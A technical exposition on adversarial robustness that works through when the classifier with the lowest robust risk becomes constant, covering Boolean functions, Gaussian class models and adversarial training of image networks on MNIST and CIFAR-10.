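This covers many other targets, including decision lists. A decision list is a sequence of rules of the form "if this bit has this value, output this label", in which the first rule that applies determines the output. Gourdeau considers lists that output 0 if x_i = 1, otherwise output 1 if x_j = 1, and then continue in any way. Whenever x_j = 1, flipping x_i changes the label, so such a target has a risk of at least 1/2 at radius 1. The constant 0 is optimal here by the pairing argument, because every string labelled 1 has x_i = 0, and setting x_i to 1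 changes its label to 0. More generally, for any decision list with one-bit rules under the uniform distribution, the constant that outputs the first rule's label minimises the robust risk at radius 1, whatever the later rules are.

The majority vote of nine bits has no decisive bit, because when seven of the bits are 1, no single flip changes the outcome. This fits the earlier finding that the constants are not optimal for this target at radius 1.

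### Two opposite kinds of function

One argument covers both parity functions and long conjunctions, although they are about as different as Boolean functions can be. The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives the sensitivity of the parity of all N bits as N at every string, the highest possible value. *Measuring logic complexity can guide pattern discovery in empirical systems* (2016) defines robustness as the share of one-bit flips that leave the output unchanged. Constants therefore have robustness 1, and the parity of all bits has robustness 0.

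The conjunction of all ten bits of a ten-bit string scores about 0.998 on the same scale. Flipping a given bit changes the output only if the other nine are all 1, which is true of one string in 512. The function outputs 1 on only one of the 1,024 strings, so the constant 0 agrees with it almost everywhere. The target's risk at radius 1 is also small, at 1.1%, but higher than the constant's because ten strings labelled 0 lie one flip away from the single string labelled 1.

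The loss of standard accuracy from a collapse therefore varies a lot. The constant loses half of the standard accuracy with parity and a tenth of a percentage point with the long conjunction. That tenth includes every input labelled 1, so if label 1 marks a rare disease, the constant misses every case.

### How much depends on the uniform distribution

It would be natural to think that the constant 0 wins for conjunctions only because label 1 is so rare. Rarity does explain why its risk is so low. It isn't needed for optimality, as one can see by making ones more common. Let each bit be 1 with probability p, independently of the others, and keep k = 10 and radius 1. The strings labelled 1 conflict with the strings that have one or two zeros among the ten bits. The constant 0 is optimal as long as label 1 is the rarer label and those conflicting strings are together at least as probable as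 the strings labelled 1:

p^10 ≤ 10·p^9·(1−p) + 45·p^8·(1−p)^2.

This holds up to p ≈ 0.93, where almost half of all inputs have label 1.

| Probability that a bit is 1 | Target | Constant 0 | Constant 1 | Lowest possible risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 73.6% | 34.9% | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 91.4% | 59.9% | 40.1% | 39.0% |

At p = 0.95, a constant is no longer optimal. The function with the lowest risk outputs 1 when at most one of the ten bits is 0. It is robustly right when there are no zeros or at least three, and its risk is only about one percentage point lower than that of the better constant.

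A more drastic change of distribution removes the collapse altogether. Suppose half of the probability is on inputs whose k bits are all 1 and the other half is on inputs whose k bits are all 0, with k greater than 2ρ. The target, still the conjunction of the k bits, has risk 1/2. It fails on the all-ones half, where one flip changes its output to 0, but is safe on the all-zeros half, where the adversary would need k flips. Each constant also has risk 1/2, because it mislabels one of the halves.

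A majority vote of the k bits has a robust risk of 0, as it did when only 000 and 111 occurred, because ρ flips are too few to change the majority. The classifier with the lowest robust risk is therefore neither the target nor a constant.

Under the same distribution, no constant is optimal for parity when k is odd. The all-ones inputs then have label 1 and the all-zeros inputs have label 0, so the majority vote again has robust risk 0 and each constant has 1/2. The parity function has robust risk 1, as it does under every distribution. A constant therefore need not be optimal even when the target function has the highest possible robust risk.

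Both proofs use the fact that, under the uniform distribution, every input of the rarer class has an equally likely partner with the other label, one bit flip away. The two-block distribution gives those partners zero probability. Real data may lie somewhere between the two distributions, and a proof for uniformly random strings doesn't establish where.

### Random flips instead of an adversary

The parity result also depends on an adversary who chooses the flips. Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018), in *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions*, study the same guessing problem with random noise. Each bit of a uniformly random string flips independently with probability δ < 1/2, and a predictor must guess the original string's label from the noisy one. They call a function self-predicting if applying it to the noisy string gives the best possible guess.

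Every parity function is self-predicting at every such noise level. The parity of the noisy string equals the original's whenever an even number of the k relevant bits have flipped, and that has probability

(1 + (1 − 2δ)^k) / 2,

which is always above 1/2. With k = 10 and δ = 0.1, one relevant bit flips on average, and the parity function is still right about 55.4% of the time. A constant is right half of the time.

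An adversary with one flip can remove even this small advantage. It picks one relevant bit and flips it if a fair coin lands heads. The altered string is then uniformly random and carries no information about the original's parity, so any classifier, including one that answers at random, is right with probability 1/2. The adversary needs the option of not flipping, because if it had to flip exactly one relevant bit every time, a classifier could output the opposite of the parity it sees and always be right. Flipping exactly two relevant bits would leave the parity unchanged, which is why *Measuring logic complexity can guide pattern discovery in empirical systems* notes that its conclusion about parity would reverse if it counted two-bit changes.

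Random noise can be enough to make a constant win for the conjunction. Weinberger and Shayevitz point out that when one of a function's labels is more common than the other, a constant has a lower error than the function itself once the noise is high enough. For a conjunction of k bits, label 1 is most likely when the k relevant bits of the noisy string are all 1, and its probability is then (1−δ)^k, where δ is the probability that each bit flips. Once this falls below 1/2, the best guess is 0 for every noisy string. For k = 10, that happens at a flip probability of about 6.7%.

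Weinberger and Shayevitz prove that the majority vote of an odd number of bits is self-predicting at every noise level. But against an adversary, the constants already score better than the majority of nine bits at radius 2.

### Learned conjunctions with superfluous variables

So far the comparison has been between ideal functions. Diochnos and colleagues study conjunctions that a learning algorithm might return, whose variables may differ from the target's. They draw inputs from the uniform distribution and write |h| for the number of variables in the learned conjunction h and |c| for the number in the target c.

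Their prediction-change robustness is the average number of bits that an adversary must flip to change the output of h. It comes to

|h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).

An input with j zeros among the variables of h needs j flips to reach output 1, and on average half of the variables are 0. The small extra term comes from the input with no zeros, which needs one flip to reach output 0. The formula does not include the target, so adding variables to h makes it look more robust whether or not they are related to the true label.

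This way of measuring robustness also appears in other papers. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) averages a classifier's robustness over uniformly random inputs. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) defines the robustness of a single decision as the smallest number of features that must change to flip it.

The constant-in-the-ball risk also rewards superfluous variables. Let u be the number of the target's variables that h lacks, and w the number of h's variables that the target lacks. For a radius r from 1 up to w − 1, Diochnos and colleagues give the risk as

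2^(−|c|) + 2^(−|h|) · [ Σ C(|h|,j) − 2^(−u) · Σ C(w,j) ],

with both sums running from j = 0 to r. The formula is easier to read as a sum of two probabilities. When the true label is 1, which has probability 2^(−|c|), h always fails, because one flip is enough to make it output 0. When the true label is 0, h fails if at most r of its own variables are 0. The subtracted sum removes the inputs labelled 1 from this count, since the 2^(−|c|) term already includes them.

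The 2^(−|c|) term equals the risk of the constant 0, so no conjunction can beat that constant, though a conjunction's risk approaches the constant's as the conjunction grows longer. For example, the target could have ten variables and the radius could be 3, with h containing all ten variables plus some superfluous ones.

| Variables in h | Standard risk | Prediction-change robustness | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
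| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (the target) | 0 | 5.0 | 17.2% | 0 |
| 15 | 0.095% | 7.5 | 1.8% | 16.8% |
| 20 | 0.098% | 10.0 | 0.21% | 17.2% |
| 100 | 0.098% | 50.0 | 0.098% | 17.2% |

Each added variable improves the prediction-change robustness and lowers the constant-in-the-ball risk, but makes the classifier slightly less accurate. With 100 variables, h outputs 1 only if all 100 bits are 1, so it is practically constant. The exact-in-the-ball risk, however, rises sharply. To cause an error of that kind, the adversary sets the target's ten bits to 1 and ensures that at least one superfluous bit is 0. It can do this within three flips from about a sixth of all strings.

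Diochnos and colleagues tested how much this matters for two standard learning algorithms on strings of 100 bits. They used 30 target sizes between 1 and 100 and ran each algorithm 500 times per size, with a new random target and training sample each time. They asked for a standard risk of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, and estimated the robustness of each learned conjunction on another 10,000 random strings.

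The algorithm FIND-S starts from the conjunction of all 100 variables. For each training example labelled 1, it drops every variable that is 0 in that example. With a target of 8 variables, about 28 of the 7,232 training examples have label 1, and FIND-S recovered every target of up to 8 variables exactly. With a target of 20 variables, the expected number of examples labelled 1 is 0.007. For targets of 20 or more variables, the sample almost always contained no examples labelled 1, so FIND-S dropped nothing and returned its starting conjunction.

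Those conjunctions had a prediction-change robustness of about 50 bits, and comparing the output with the original label gave almost the same figure. When measured as the average distance to an input that h really mislabels, robustness was about half the size of the target, or about 10 bits for a target of 20 variables. The figure of 50 is hard to take as evidence of a robust classifier, because it describes the conjunction that FIND-S started with, before it had learned from any examples. Standard accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The average error was below 0.0001 for targets of 14 to 99 variables, because a near-constant function is almost always right when label 1 almost never occurs.

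The other algorithm, the swapping algorithm, comes from Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability, which treats evolution as a form of learning. It tries adding, removing or swapping a variable in its current conjunction, and moves to a variant when it finds one that predicts measurably better. With a permitted risk of 0.01, it never keeps more than 8 variables. It identifies smaller targets exactly and approximates larger ones by a conjunction of 8 variables, for which the formula gives a prediction-change robustness of about 4 bits. The three measures of robustness nearly coincided for targets of 20 or more variables and differed slightly for targets of 9 to 19.

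For a target of 50 variables, prediction-change robustness is 50 bits for the FIND-S result and 4 bits for the swapping algorithm's. Half of the variables that produce the higher score are not in the target.

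## How does the best classifier change before it becomes constant?

For parity, a constant is the best classifier from radius 1. For the majority vote of nine bits, a constant becomes best only at radius 3, and at radius 2 a vote with a shifted threshold is slightly better than a constant. Shifting the threshold in this way gives the best classifier for every majority vote over an odd number of bits.

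### A majority vote with a moving threshold

Let n be odd, let all strings be equally likely, and let m = (n+1)/2, so that the target outputs 1 when at least m bits are 1. Let layer w be the set of strings with exactly w ones, and let h be the function that outputs 1 when at least t bits are 1. An adversary with ρ flips can change the number of ones by up to ρ, so it can change h's output on the 2ρ layers from t − ρ to t + ρ − 1. If t is within ρ of m, every string that h mislabels is also in these layers, so h fails on exactly these layers.

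For the target, t = m and the 2ρ layers are the central ones, which contain the most strings. Raising t moves the failures to thinner layers. This helps until t = m + ρ, when the function fails only on layers m to m + 2ρ − 1, just above the middle. At that point it is robustly right on every string labelled 0, so raising t further can only lose strings labelled 1. The best threshold is therefore

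(n+1)/2 + ρ.

By symmetry, (n+1)/2 − ρ does equally well, and this gives the threshold of 3 that beat the constants for nine bits.

So far this only compares thresholds. To rule out every other function, we can divide the hypercube into symmetric chains, a standard construction in combinatorics. Each chain starts in some layer k and adds one 1 at a time until it reaches layer n − k. Half of its strings therefore have label 0 and half label 1. Let s be the smaller of 2ρ and the number of strings in one half. Pair each of the first s strings above the middle with the string s steps below it in the same chain. The lower string always has label 0, and the two differ in s ≤ 2ρ bits, so they conflict. Across all chains, these pairs use every string in layers m to m + 2ρ − 1 exactly once. Any function fails on at least one member of each pair, so none has a lower risk than the shifted vote.

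For 101 bits the numbers are as follows.

| Radius | Best threshold | Inputs on which the best classifier outputs 1 | Lowest risk | Target's risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 51 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 52 | 42.1% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 54 | 27.5% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16.0% | 47.7% | 68.0% |
| 10 | 61 | 2.3% | 49.997% | 95.4% |
| 26 | none needed (constant) | 0 or 100% | 50% | over 99.99% |

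At radius 5, the best classifier mislabels 34.0% of unaltered strings and is unstable on another 13.7%. The target mislabels none but is unstable on 68.0%.

A constant is exactly optimal once the 2ρ layers above the middle include every string labelled 1, which happens when ρ ≥ (n+1)/4. It is nearly optimal at much smaller radii. The number of ones has a standard deviation of √n/2, so these layers already include nearly all the strings labelled 1 when ρ is about √n. With 10,001 bits, the lowest robust risk at radius 100 is 49.997%, compared with 50% for a constant, although a constant isn't exactly optimal until radius 2,501. The radius at which a constant becomes exactly optimal can therefore be much larger than the radius at which a useful robust classifier stops existing.

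### Two Gaussian classes

For real-valued inputs, the change can be sudden. Suppose two classes are equally common and their inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, with mean μ for class 1 and −μ for class 0. The distributions overlap, so the same input can come with either label. The robust risk compares the classifier's output with the label that came with the input.

A classifier that outputs 1 above a threshold t fails on class 1 below t + ε and on class 0 above t − ε. Writing Z for a standard normal variable, its risk is

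- 1/2 − (1/2)·Pr( |σZ − t| < μ − ε ) when ε < μ;
- 1/2 + (1/2)·Pr( |σZ − t| < ε − μ ) when ε > μ.

Both probabilities are largest at t = 0, so the midpoint is the best threshold when ε < μ and the worst when ε > μ. At ε = μ, every threshold has a robust risk of 1/2.

Shifting the inputs shows that no other classifier does better. If ε < μ, the adversary can move every class 1 input down by ε and every class 0 input up by ε. The altered inputs follow two normal distributions with means ±(μ − ε), and a threshold at the midpoint separates them most accurately. Its error on the altered inputs equals its robust risk on the original data. If ε ≥ μ, the adversary can move both classes by μ, so that their distributions coincide. Every classifier is then wrong half of the time on the altered inputs, so a constant is optimal. Each class 1 input x forms a conflicting pair with an equally likely class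 0 input at x − 2μ.

With μ = σ = 1 the risks are:

| ε | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at 2 | Either constant | Lowest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15.9% | 42.1% | 50% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 47.0% | 50% | 30.9% |
| 0.9 | 46.0% | 49.5% | 50% | 46.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 53.0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 57.9% | 50% | 50% |

On an unbounded space, this collapse happens at ε = μ whatever σ is, even when the classes barely overlap. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.01, the robust risk of the midpoint threshold is about 3 in 10 million at ε = 0.95 and one half at ε = 1.

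When ε > μ, both constant classifiers minimise the robust risk, although they give every input opposite labels, and this matters for training. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, so learning algorithms usually give each input a real-valued score, use its sign as the label and minimise a smoother loss of the score. Frank (2024) proves in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for data with a density, minimising a convex loss under attack is guaranteed to minimise the robust risk if and only if the robust-risk minimiser is unique, ignoring changes that do not affect its risk. For the two Gaussian classes, this guarantee holds exactly when ε < μ.

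A score of +δ above the midpoint and −δ below it shows what goes wrong. When ε ≥ μ, the adversary can make every input equally likely to come from either class, so no score function has a lower convex loss than a score of 0 everywhere. The loss of the ±δ score approaches this minimum as δ shrinks, but its sign still gives the midpoint classifier, whose robust risk at ε = 1.5 is 69.1%.

### When one class is rarer

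The sudden switch depends on the classes being equally common. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, solve the problem for any class proportions, in any number of dimensions, with Euclidean distance. If class 1 has probability π and σ = 1, the best threshold along the line through the two means is

ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(μ − ε)) for ε < μ.

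As ε approaches μ the threshold runs off to infinity. The shifted classes become harder to tell apart, so it takes a more extreme input to outweigh the fact that one class is more common. For μ = 1 and π = 0.2, which is also the example Dobriban and colleagues plot at ε = 0.5, the formula gives:

| ε | Best threshold | Inputs assigned to the rarer class | Lowest risk | Better constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
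| 0 | 0.69 | 16.0% | 11.2% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 7.7% | 18.6% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 2.77 | 0.8% | 19.98% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6.93 | under one in a billion | just under 20% | 20% |

The constant classifier is not exactly optimal until ε = 1, but at ε = 0.75 the best classifier already misclassifies nearly all of the rarer class.

The proof that no curved or broken-up region does better than a half-space relies on a geometric fact about Gaussian distributions. Among all regions with a given probability, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by ε. So for any classifier, there is a linear one whose standard and robust risks are both no higher. When the classes are equally common, a threshold at the midpoint minimises both risks up to ε = μ. When one class is more common, the threshold that minimises standard risk differs from the one that minimises robust risk at every positive ε,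 so no classifier minimises both, however large the model or the training set.

### Small regions disappear first

A threshold splits the line into two regions, but a classifier may have more. Suppose it outputs 1 on an interval no longer than 2ε and 0 on both sides. At an input in the interval labelled 1, the classifier is robustly right only if the interval contains every point within ε of that input, which is possible for at most one point. The interval may also cause robust errors at nearby inputs labelled 0, so changing its output to 0 cannot raise the robust risk.

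Frank's *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* proves a precise version of this for one-dimensional data with a density. Every minimiser is equivalent to one whose intervals, and the gaps between them, are all longer than 2ε. Two minimisers are equivalent if switching the output on any part of the set where they differ still gives a minimiser. If the data fill an interval and both labels are possible throughout it, the number of regions also can't increase as ε grows.

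The theorem makes it possible to compute all minimisers. Let p₁ and p₀ be the densities of inputs with each label, scaled by how common the label is. If a is the left end of an interval with output 1, moving a slightly to the right loses inputs labelled 1 near a + ε and gains inputs labelled 0 near a − ε. At the best position these balance, where the densities are continuous:

p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε).

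A mirrored equation holds at right ends, and a condition on the slopes rules out points that satisfy either equation but are not minima. One finds the points that meet these conditions, then forms every classifier whose ends are among them and whose intervals and gaps are longer than 2ε. After setting aside equivalent classifiers, one compares the risks of the rest with those of the two constants.

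In one of Frank's examples the inputs lie between −1 and 1. The label is 0 from −1/4 to 1/4, a stretch that holds a tenth of the probability, and 1 elsewhere. As ε grows, the best classifier's middle region narrows by ε on each side, just as the majority vote's threshold moved by ρ, and the classifier's risk is 0.8ε. At ε = 1/8 the region is 1/4 wide, which is 2ε, and the risk reaches 0.1, the same as always answering 1. The constant is optimal from there on. The target's risk over this range is 1.6ε, so the constant matches it at ε = 1/16 and has lower risk for larger ε.

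A second example combines a gradual change with a jump. Label 1 has density (1 − x)/3 and label 0 has density (1 + x)/6, again between −1 and 1. The best classifier outputs 1 below (1 + ε)/3 and 0 above it, with a risk of (2/9)(1 + ε)². This threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.41 as ε grows from 0 to √1.5 − 1, about 0.22. Beyond that value of ε, the best classifier is the constant 1, even though the region with output 0 covered more than a quarter of the range just before the jump.

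When labels are noisier, the best classifier becomes constant at a smaller ε. Frank considers inputs spread uniformly from −1 to 1, where positive inputs have label 1 and negative inputs have label 0, each with probability 3/4. The constant classifiers become optimal at ε = 1/3. They would become optimal at ε = 1/2 if the labels always matched the input's sign in this way, and at ε = 1/11 if they matched only 55% of the time.

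For some distributions, the best classifier never becomes exactly constant. Frank finds that if two Gaussian classes have the same mean but different spreads, and the narrower one has the higher peak, the best classifier assigns an interval around the mean to the narrower class at every radius. The interval widens as the radius grows but never covers the whole line, because the wider class always dominates far enough from the mean. For equally common classes with standard deviations 1 and 2, the interval's half-width grows from 1.36 at ε = 0 to 3.57 at ε = 1 and 6.33 at ε = 2, while the lowest risk rises from 33.9% to 49.4% and then to 49.999%.

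Frank proves that, in more than one dimension, every minimiser has an equivalent one whose output-1 region is a union of balls of radius ε, and another whose output-0 region is such a union. But some distributions have no minimiser with such balls touching every boundary point from both sides, as the one-dimensional theorem would suggest. Finding a general method for identifying all minimisers in higher dimensions remains an open problem.

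### A whole class can disappear

With three classes, the best classifier can stop using one label while still separating the other two. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with three Gaussian classes centred at −μ, 0 and μ, which make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The middle class occupies an interval between the others, so a perturbation can push its points across a boundary on either side. If that interval is no wider than 2ε, the classifier is never robustly correct on the middle class, and dropping that label would lower the robust risk.

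We can use their formulas to work through an example with μ = 2 and σ = 1. The formulas cover classifiers that split the line into at most three intervals, one for each class in order.

| ε | Best risk with all three labels | Best risk without the middle label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.5% | 31.6% |
| 0.25 | 29.3% | 32.8% |
| 0.5 | 39.8% | 34.7% |

The two options tie at an ε of about 0.35. The middle interval is still about 1.76 wide just below that value, far more than 2ε, but it disappears just above it, so the classifier mislabels every input from a class with 30% of the data. The classifier continues to separate the outer classes until ε = 2, when the adversary can move all three classes onto the same distribution and a constant becomes optimal.

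Since the region for the middle class jumps from wide to empty, a tiny change in the class proportions can also change the best classifier completely. The lowest risk changes smoothly in this model, but *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example where it jumps. There, the adversary can just barely move inputs from three classes to a common point, and the lowest risk is 2/3 even if the classifier may answer at random. If the third class is any further away, the adversary can bring only the other two together, and the lowest risk is 1/3.

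### Robust risk as a penalty on boundary length

These cases have a common geometric explanation, because the instability term comes only from inputs within ε of a boundary between two outputs. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, use a formula due to Bungert and colleagues that writes the robust risk in terms of this boundary:

robust risk = standard risk + ε × perimeter,

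where the perimeter is the instability term divided by ε. For small ε it approaches the ordinary length of the boundary (or its area, in higher dimensions), with each stretch weighted by how much data lies there. In the Gaussian example with μ = σ = 1, the boundary is the single point 0 and the density of the data there is 0.242. At ε = 0.1 the approximation gives an instability of 2.4%, and the exact value is 2.5%.

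As ε grows, each stretch of decision boundary adds more to the robust risk, so the best classifier stops giving a separate label to the regions that have the most boundary for the accuracy they add. These regions are small or thin, or their labels are nearly evenly mixed.

Consider a round patch of radius r in the plane, with inputs spread evenly in and around it. If every input in the patch has label 1 and every input outside has label 0, predicting 1 in a smaller round region inside the patch gives a lower robust risk than always predicting 0 whenever r > 2ε. If only 60% of inputs on each side have the majority label, always predicting 0 loses much less accuracy in the patch, but the robust error from having a boundary is nearly as large as before. Predicting 1 in part of the patch then lowers the robust risk only if r is more than about 10.9ε.

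In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) base a general bound on this choice between erasing and retaining a region. Let E be a classifier's standard risk minus the lowest possible standard risk, and let B be its prediction-change risk. They prove that the classifier's robust risk exceeds the lowest possible standard risk by at least (E + B)/2 and at most E + B. These limits depend only on E for a constant classifier, which has B = 0, and only on B for the most accurate classifier, which has E = 0.

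Even if the learner knows the distribution exactly, the robust risk that a small radius must add in the worst case depends on how often the probability of label 1 can cross one half. If it crosses rarely, the added risk is proportional to the radius, as expected for a boundary of fixed length. A rougher probability can cross many times within a short distance. At each crossing, the classifier must either keep a boundary, which adds risk from the points near it, or remove the boundary and predict the less likely label on one side. The added risk then shrinks more slowly than the radius. In one such case, it is proportional to the radius to the power 3/4, so halving the radius reduces it by about 40% instead of by half.

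### What happens at very small radii

The ordinary Bayes classifier outputs the more probable label at each input and has the lowest standard risk. Morris and Murray prove that robust-risk minimisers approach this classifier as ε goes to 0, provided that the two scaled class densities vary smoothly and cross cleanly where they are equal. Earlier work had shown that the total volume on which the two classifiers disagree goes to 0, but a minimiser could still have tiny regions far from the true boundary. Their result rules this out within any bounded part of the space because it bounds the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point in one classifier's region to the other's region.

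The rate they prove is weak. In d dimensions the distance is at most of order ε^(1/(d+2)), so for a 784-pixel image, halving the bound requires dividing ε by 2^786. They expect the true rate to be proportional to ε. Frank's one-dimensional results support this. They show that the boundary of a minimiser stays within ε of the Bayes boundary if the inputs are uniform on an interval and the label probabilities vary continuously and cross one half only finitely often.

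This is consistent with a constant becoming optimal for parity at radius 1, because a radius is small only relative to the size of the target's regions. Suppose that inputs are uniform on a circle divided into an even number of arcs of length w, with alternating labels. Matching inputs across each boundary shows that the lowest robust risk is 2ε/w until ε = w/4, after which a constant is optimal. Narrower arcs make a constant optimal at smaller radii, but there are always some positive radii at which it is not yet optimal. Parity has no such radii, because the hypercube has no radius between 0 and 1.

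## Do image classifiers trained for robustness become constant?

Researchers usually train robust image classifiers by adversarial training. This procedure adjusts a network's weights θ to minimise the average of the worst loss near each training image:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ max { loss(θ, x', y_i) : x' within ε of x_i }.

The loss is normally cross-entropy, and every altered copy of the image keeps the original label y_i, so the procedure minimises a smooth substitute for the constant-in-the-ball risk. Computing the inner maximum exactly is too slow for large networks, so most researchers approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018) made standard. PGD starts at a random point within ε of the image, takes small steps that raise the loss, and moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever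 a step leaves the ball. It can miss the worst perturbation, so the error it finds may be lower than the true robust error.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes of equal or nearly equal size, so a constant classifier has an error of about 90% on them at every radius. Under cross-entropy, the best constant gives each class a probability of 1/10 and has a loss of log 10, or about 2.30. If a network finishes training at this loss, either no available function does better or training did not find one that does. Finding one function with a lower robust risk rules out collapse.

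### When a linear model becomes constant

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, prove that a constant classifier can minimise the adversarial loss among linear models, which score each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values. If all the weights are zero, each of K classes gets probability 1/K and the loss is log K, whatever the adversary does. According to their theorem, no other weights have a lower adversarial loss once the perturbation radius is large enough.

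The sufficient radius in their proof depends on the weights, but a short argument gives one that works for all weights. The models have no constant term, so they give an all-black image a score of zero for every class and a loss of log K. Once the adversary can turn every training image black, no weights can bring the adversarial loss below log K.

For two equally common classes, one can find the exact radius. With labels y = ±1, Liu and colleagues write the adversarial loss of logistic regression as the average of

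log( 1 + exp( −y w·x + ε‖w‖* ) ),

where ‖w‖* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change w·x. This loss is convex in w, so zero weights are optimal unless some small step away from zero lowers it. A small step to w changes the loss by about

(1/2)·( ε‖w‖* − w·m ),

where m is half the difference between the two class means. Some w makes this negative exactly when ε is smaller than the length of m, measured in the adversary's norm. Logistic regression therefore becomes constant when ε reaches half the distance between the class means. For the two Gaussian classes considered earlier, this is also the radius at which a constant minimises the robust risk among all functions.

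For other data, logistic regression can become constant at much too small an ε. Suppose that 80% of class 1 lies at 1 and 20% at −3, and that class 0 is the mirror image. The class means are 0.2 and −0.2, so the model is constant from ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.5, a threshold at zero still has a robust error of 20%, compared with 50% for a constant. This threshold is also a linear classifier, but training doesn't select it because the 20% of points far on the wrong side add so much to the loss. The constant therefore minimises the training loss but not the robust risk.

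Liu and colleagues note that their theorem does not extend to deep networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. However, they still saw some networks become constant functions.

### Networks that get stuck

Madry and colleagues had already found that a small convolutional network trained on MNIST against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training made the same network accurate. They attributed this to the network's limited capacity, meaning it was too small to represent a robust classifier.

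Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that robust training can fail even when a network has enough capacity. They trained versions of LeNet, an early convolutional design, on MNIST with ε = 0.4 and varied the number of units in each layer. At width factors of 4 and 2, compared with 16 for their standard network, training with a fixed ε failed to converge. But the same narrow networks reached competitive robust error when ε started at zero and rose gradually to 0.4. They could therefore represent a much better function than a constant, even though training at the full radius from the start had not produced one. A failed training run is thus weak evidence of insufficient capacity, although these experiments do not prove that the network of Madry and colleagues could have been trained successfully in the same way.

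Robust training is difficult partly because a freshly initialised network is already close to a constant. Liu and colleagues drew random weights and computed the average adversarial loss on the training images. For CIFAR-10 it was between 2.303 and 2.307 at radii up to 8/255, and for MNIST between 2.303 and 2.343 at radii up to 0.4. These values are all close to log 10, the loss of a constant classifier that gives ten classes equal probability. Training has to move the network away from this region, and a large radius makes that harder. During the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, networks trained with a larger radius had smaller gradients, so their weights moved less and their robust error fell more slowly.

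On CIFAR-10 this was only a delay. At ε = 8/255, a ResNet18 (a widely used 18-layer network) trained with a fixed radius reached a robust error of about 57% under the strongest attack tested, which is high but well below the 90% error of a constant classifier.

A network can also become permanently constant. Most modern networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero on all the training data is called dead. Adversarial training favors dead units because no perturbation changes their output. Liu and colleagues explain that if every unit in one layer is dead, the later layers receive the same input for every training image, so the network's output is constant. The earlier layers receive no gradient, so they stop learning and cannot revive the dead layer. In their experience, this usually happens when the network is narrow and ε is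 large.

Even after a network escapes the starting region, training has trouble converging. A small change in the weights can move the worst perturbation of an image to a different part of the ball, which makes the gradient jump. Liu and colleagues prove that the possible size of this jump grows in proportion to ε. They also measured larger gradients near the end of training, and sharper minima, when ε was larger.

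Gradually raising the radius during training also helped networks of ordinary width. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the standard LeNet had a robust error under PGD of 8.6% when trained with a fixed radius and 6.6% when trained with a rising one. Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients, raised these errors to 19.6% and 16.8%. The PGD figures are therefore too optimistic, but even the higher errors are far below the 90% error of a constant classifier.

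### Starting from a smaller radius

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) investigated whether adversarial training fails at large radii because of optimisation or because no good classifier exists. They report that Sharma and Chen (2018) found that adversarial training on MNIST did no better than random guessing at ε = 0.4 and above. In their own experiments, training from random initial weights similarly failed to reduce the loss substantially for ε above about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, initialisation or PGD settings made little difference.

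They then trained a network at ε = 0.3 for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, and started from its weights to train for five more epochs at ε = 0.4. This time the loss fell. A second method, which raised ε by 0.01 each epoch, worked equally well. The table gives accuracy on MNIST test images under a PGD attack with 200 steps. A constant classifier would score about 10% in every column.

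| Training on MNIST | Unaltered images | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At 0.3 only | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| At 0.3, then at 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Radius rising from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

So a constant classifier does not minimise the robust risk at ε = 0.4, provided the attacks were reasonably strong. Shaeiri and colleagues also tried longer attacks with smaller steps and attacks that do not use the network's gradients, and the accuracy at 0.4 did not fall much.

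Starting from the weights of an ordinarily trained network did not help. To see why, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss along a straight line between a network's initial and final weights. From random weights, the curve was convex for small ε and became non-convex as ε grew, so a method that only follows the local slope might never reach the low-loss end of the line. From weights already robust at ε = 0.3, the curve was close to convex.

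Liu and colleagues trained their standard LeNet from random weights at a fixed ε = 0.4, which Shaeiri and colleagues could not do with their own network. The learning rate may explain part of the difference, because Liu and colleagues used a rate ten times smaller and found that training with a fixed radius worked only for a narrow range of rates. The radius at which training fails seems to depend on the network and its settings, as one would expect from an optimisation failure, whereas a true collapse would occur at the same radius for every network.

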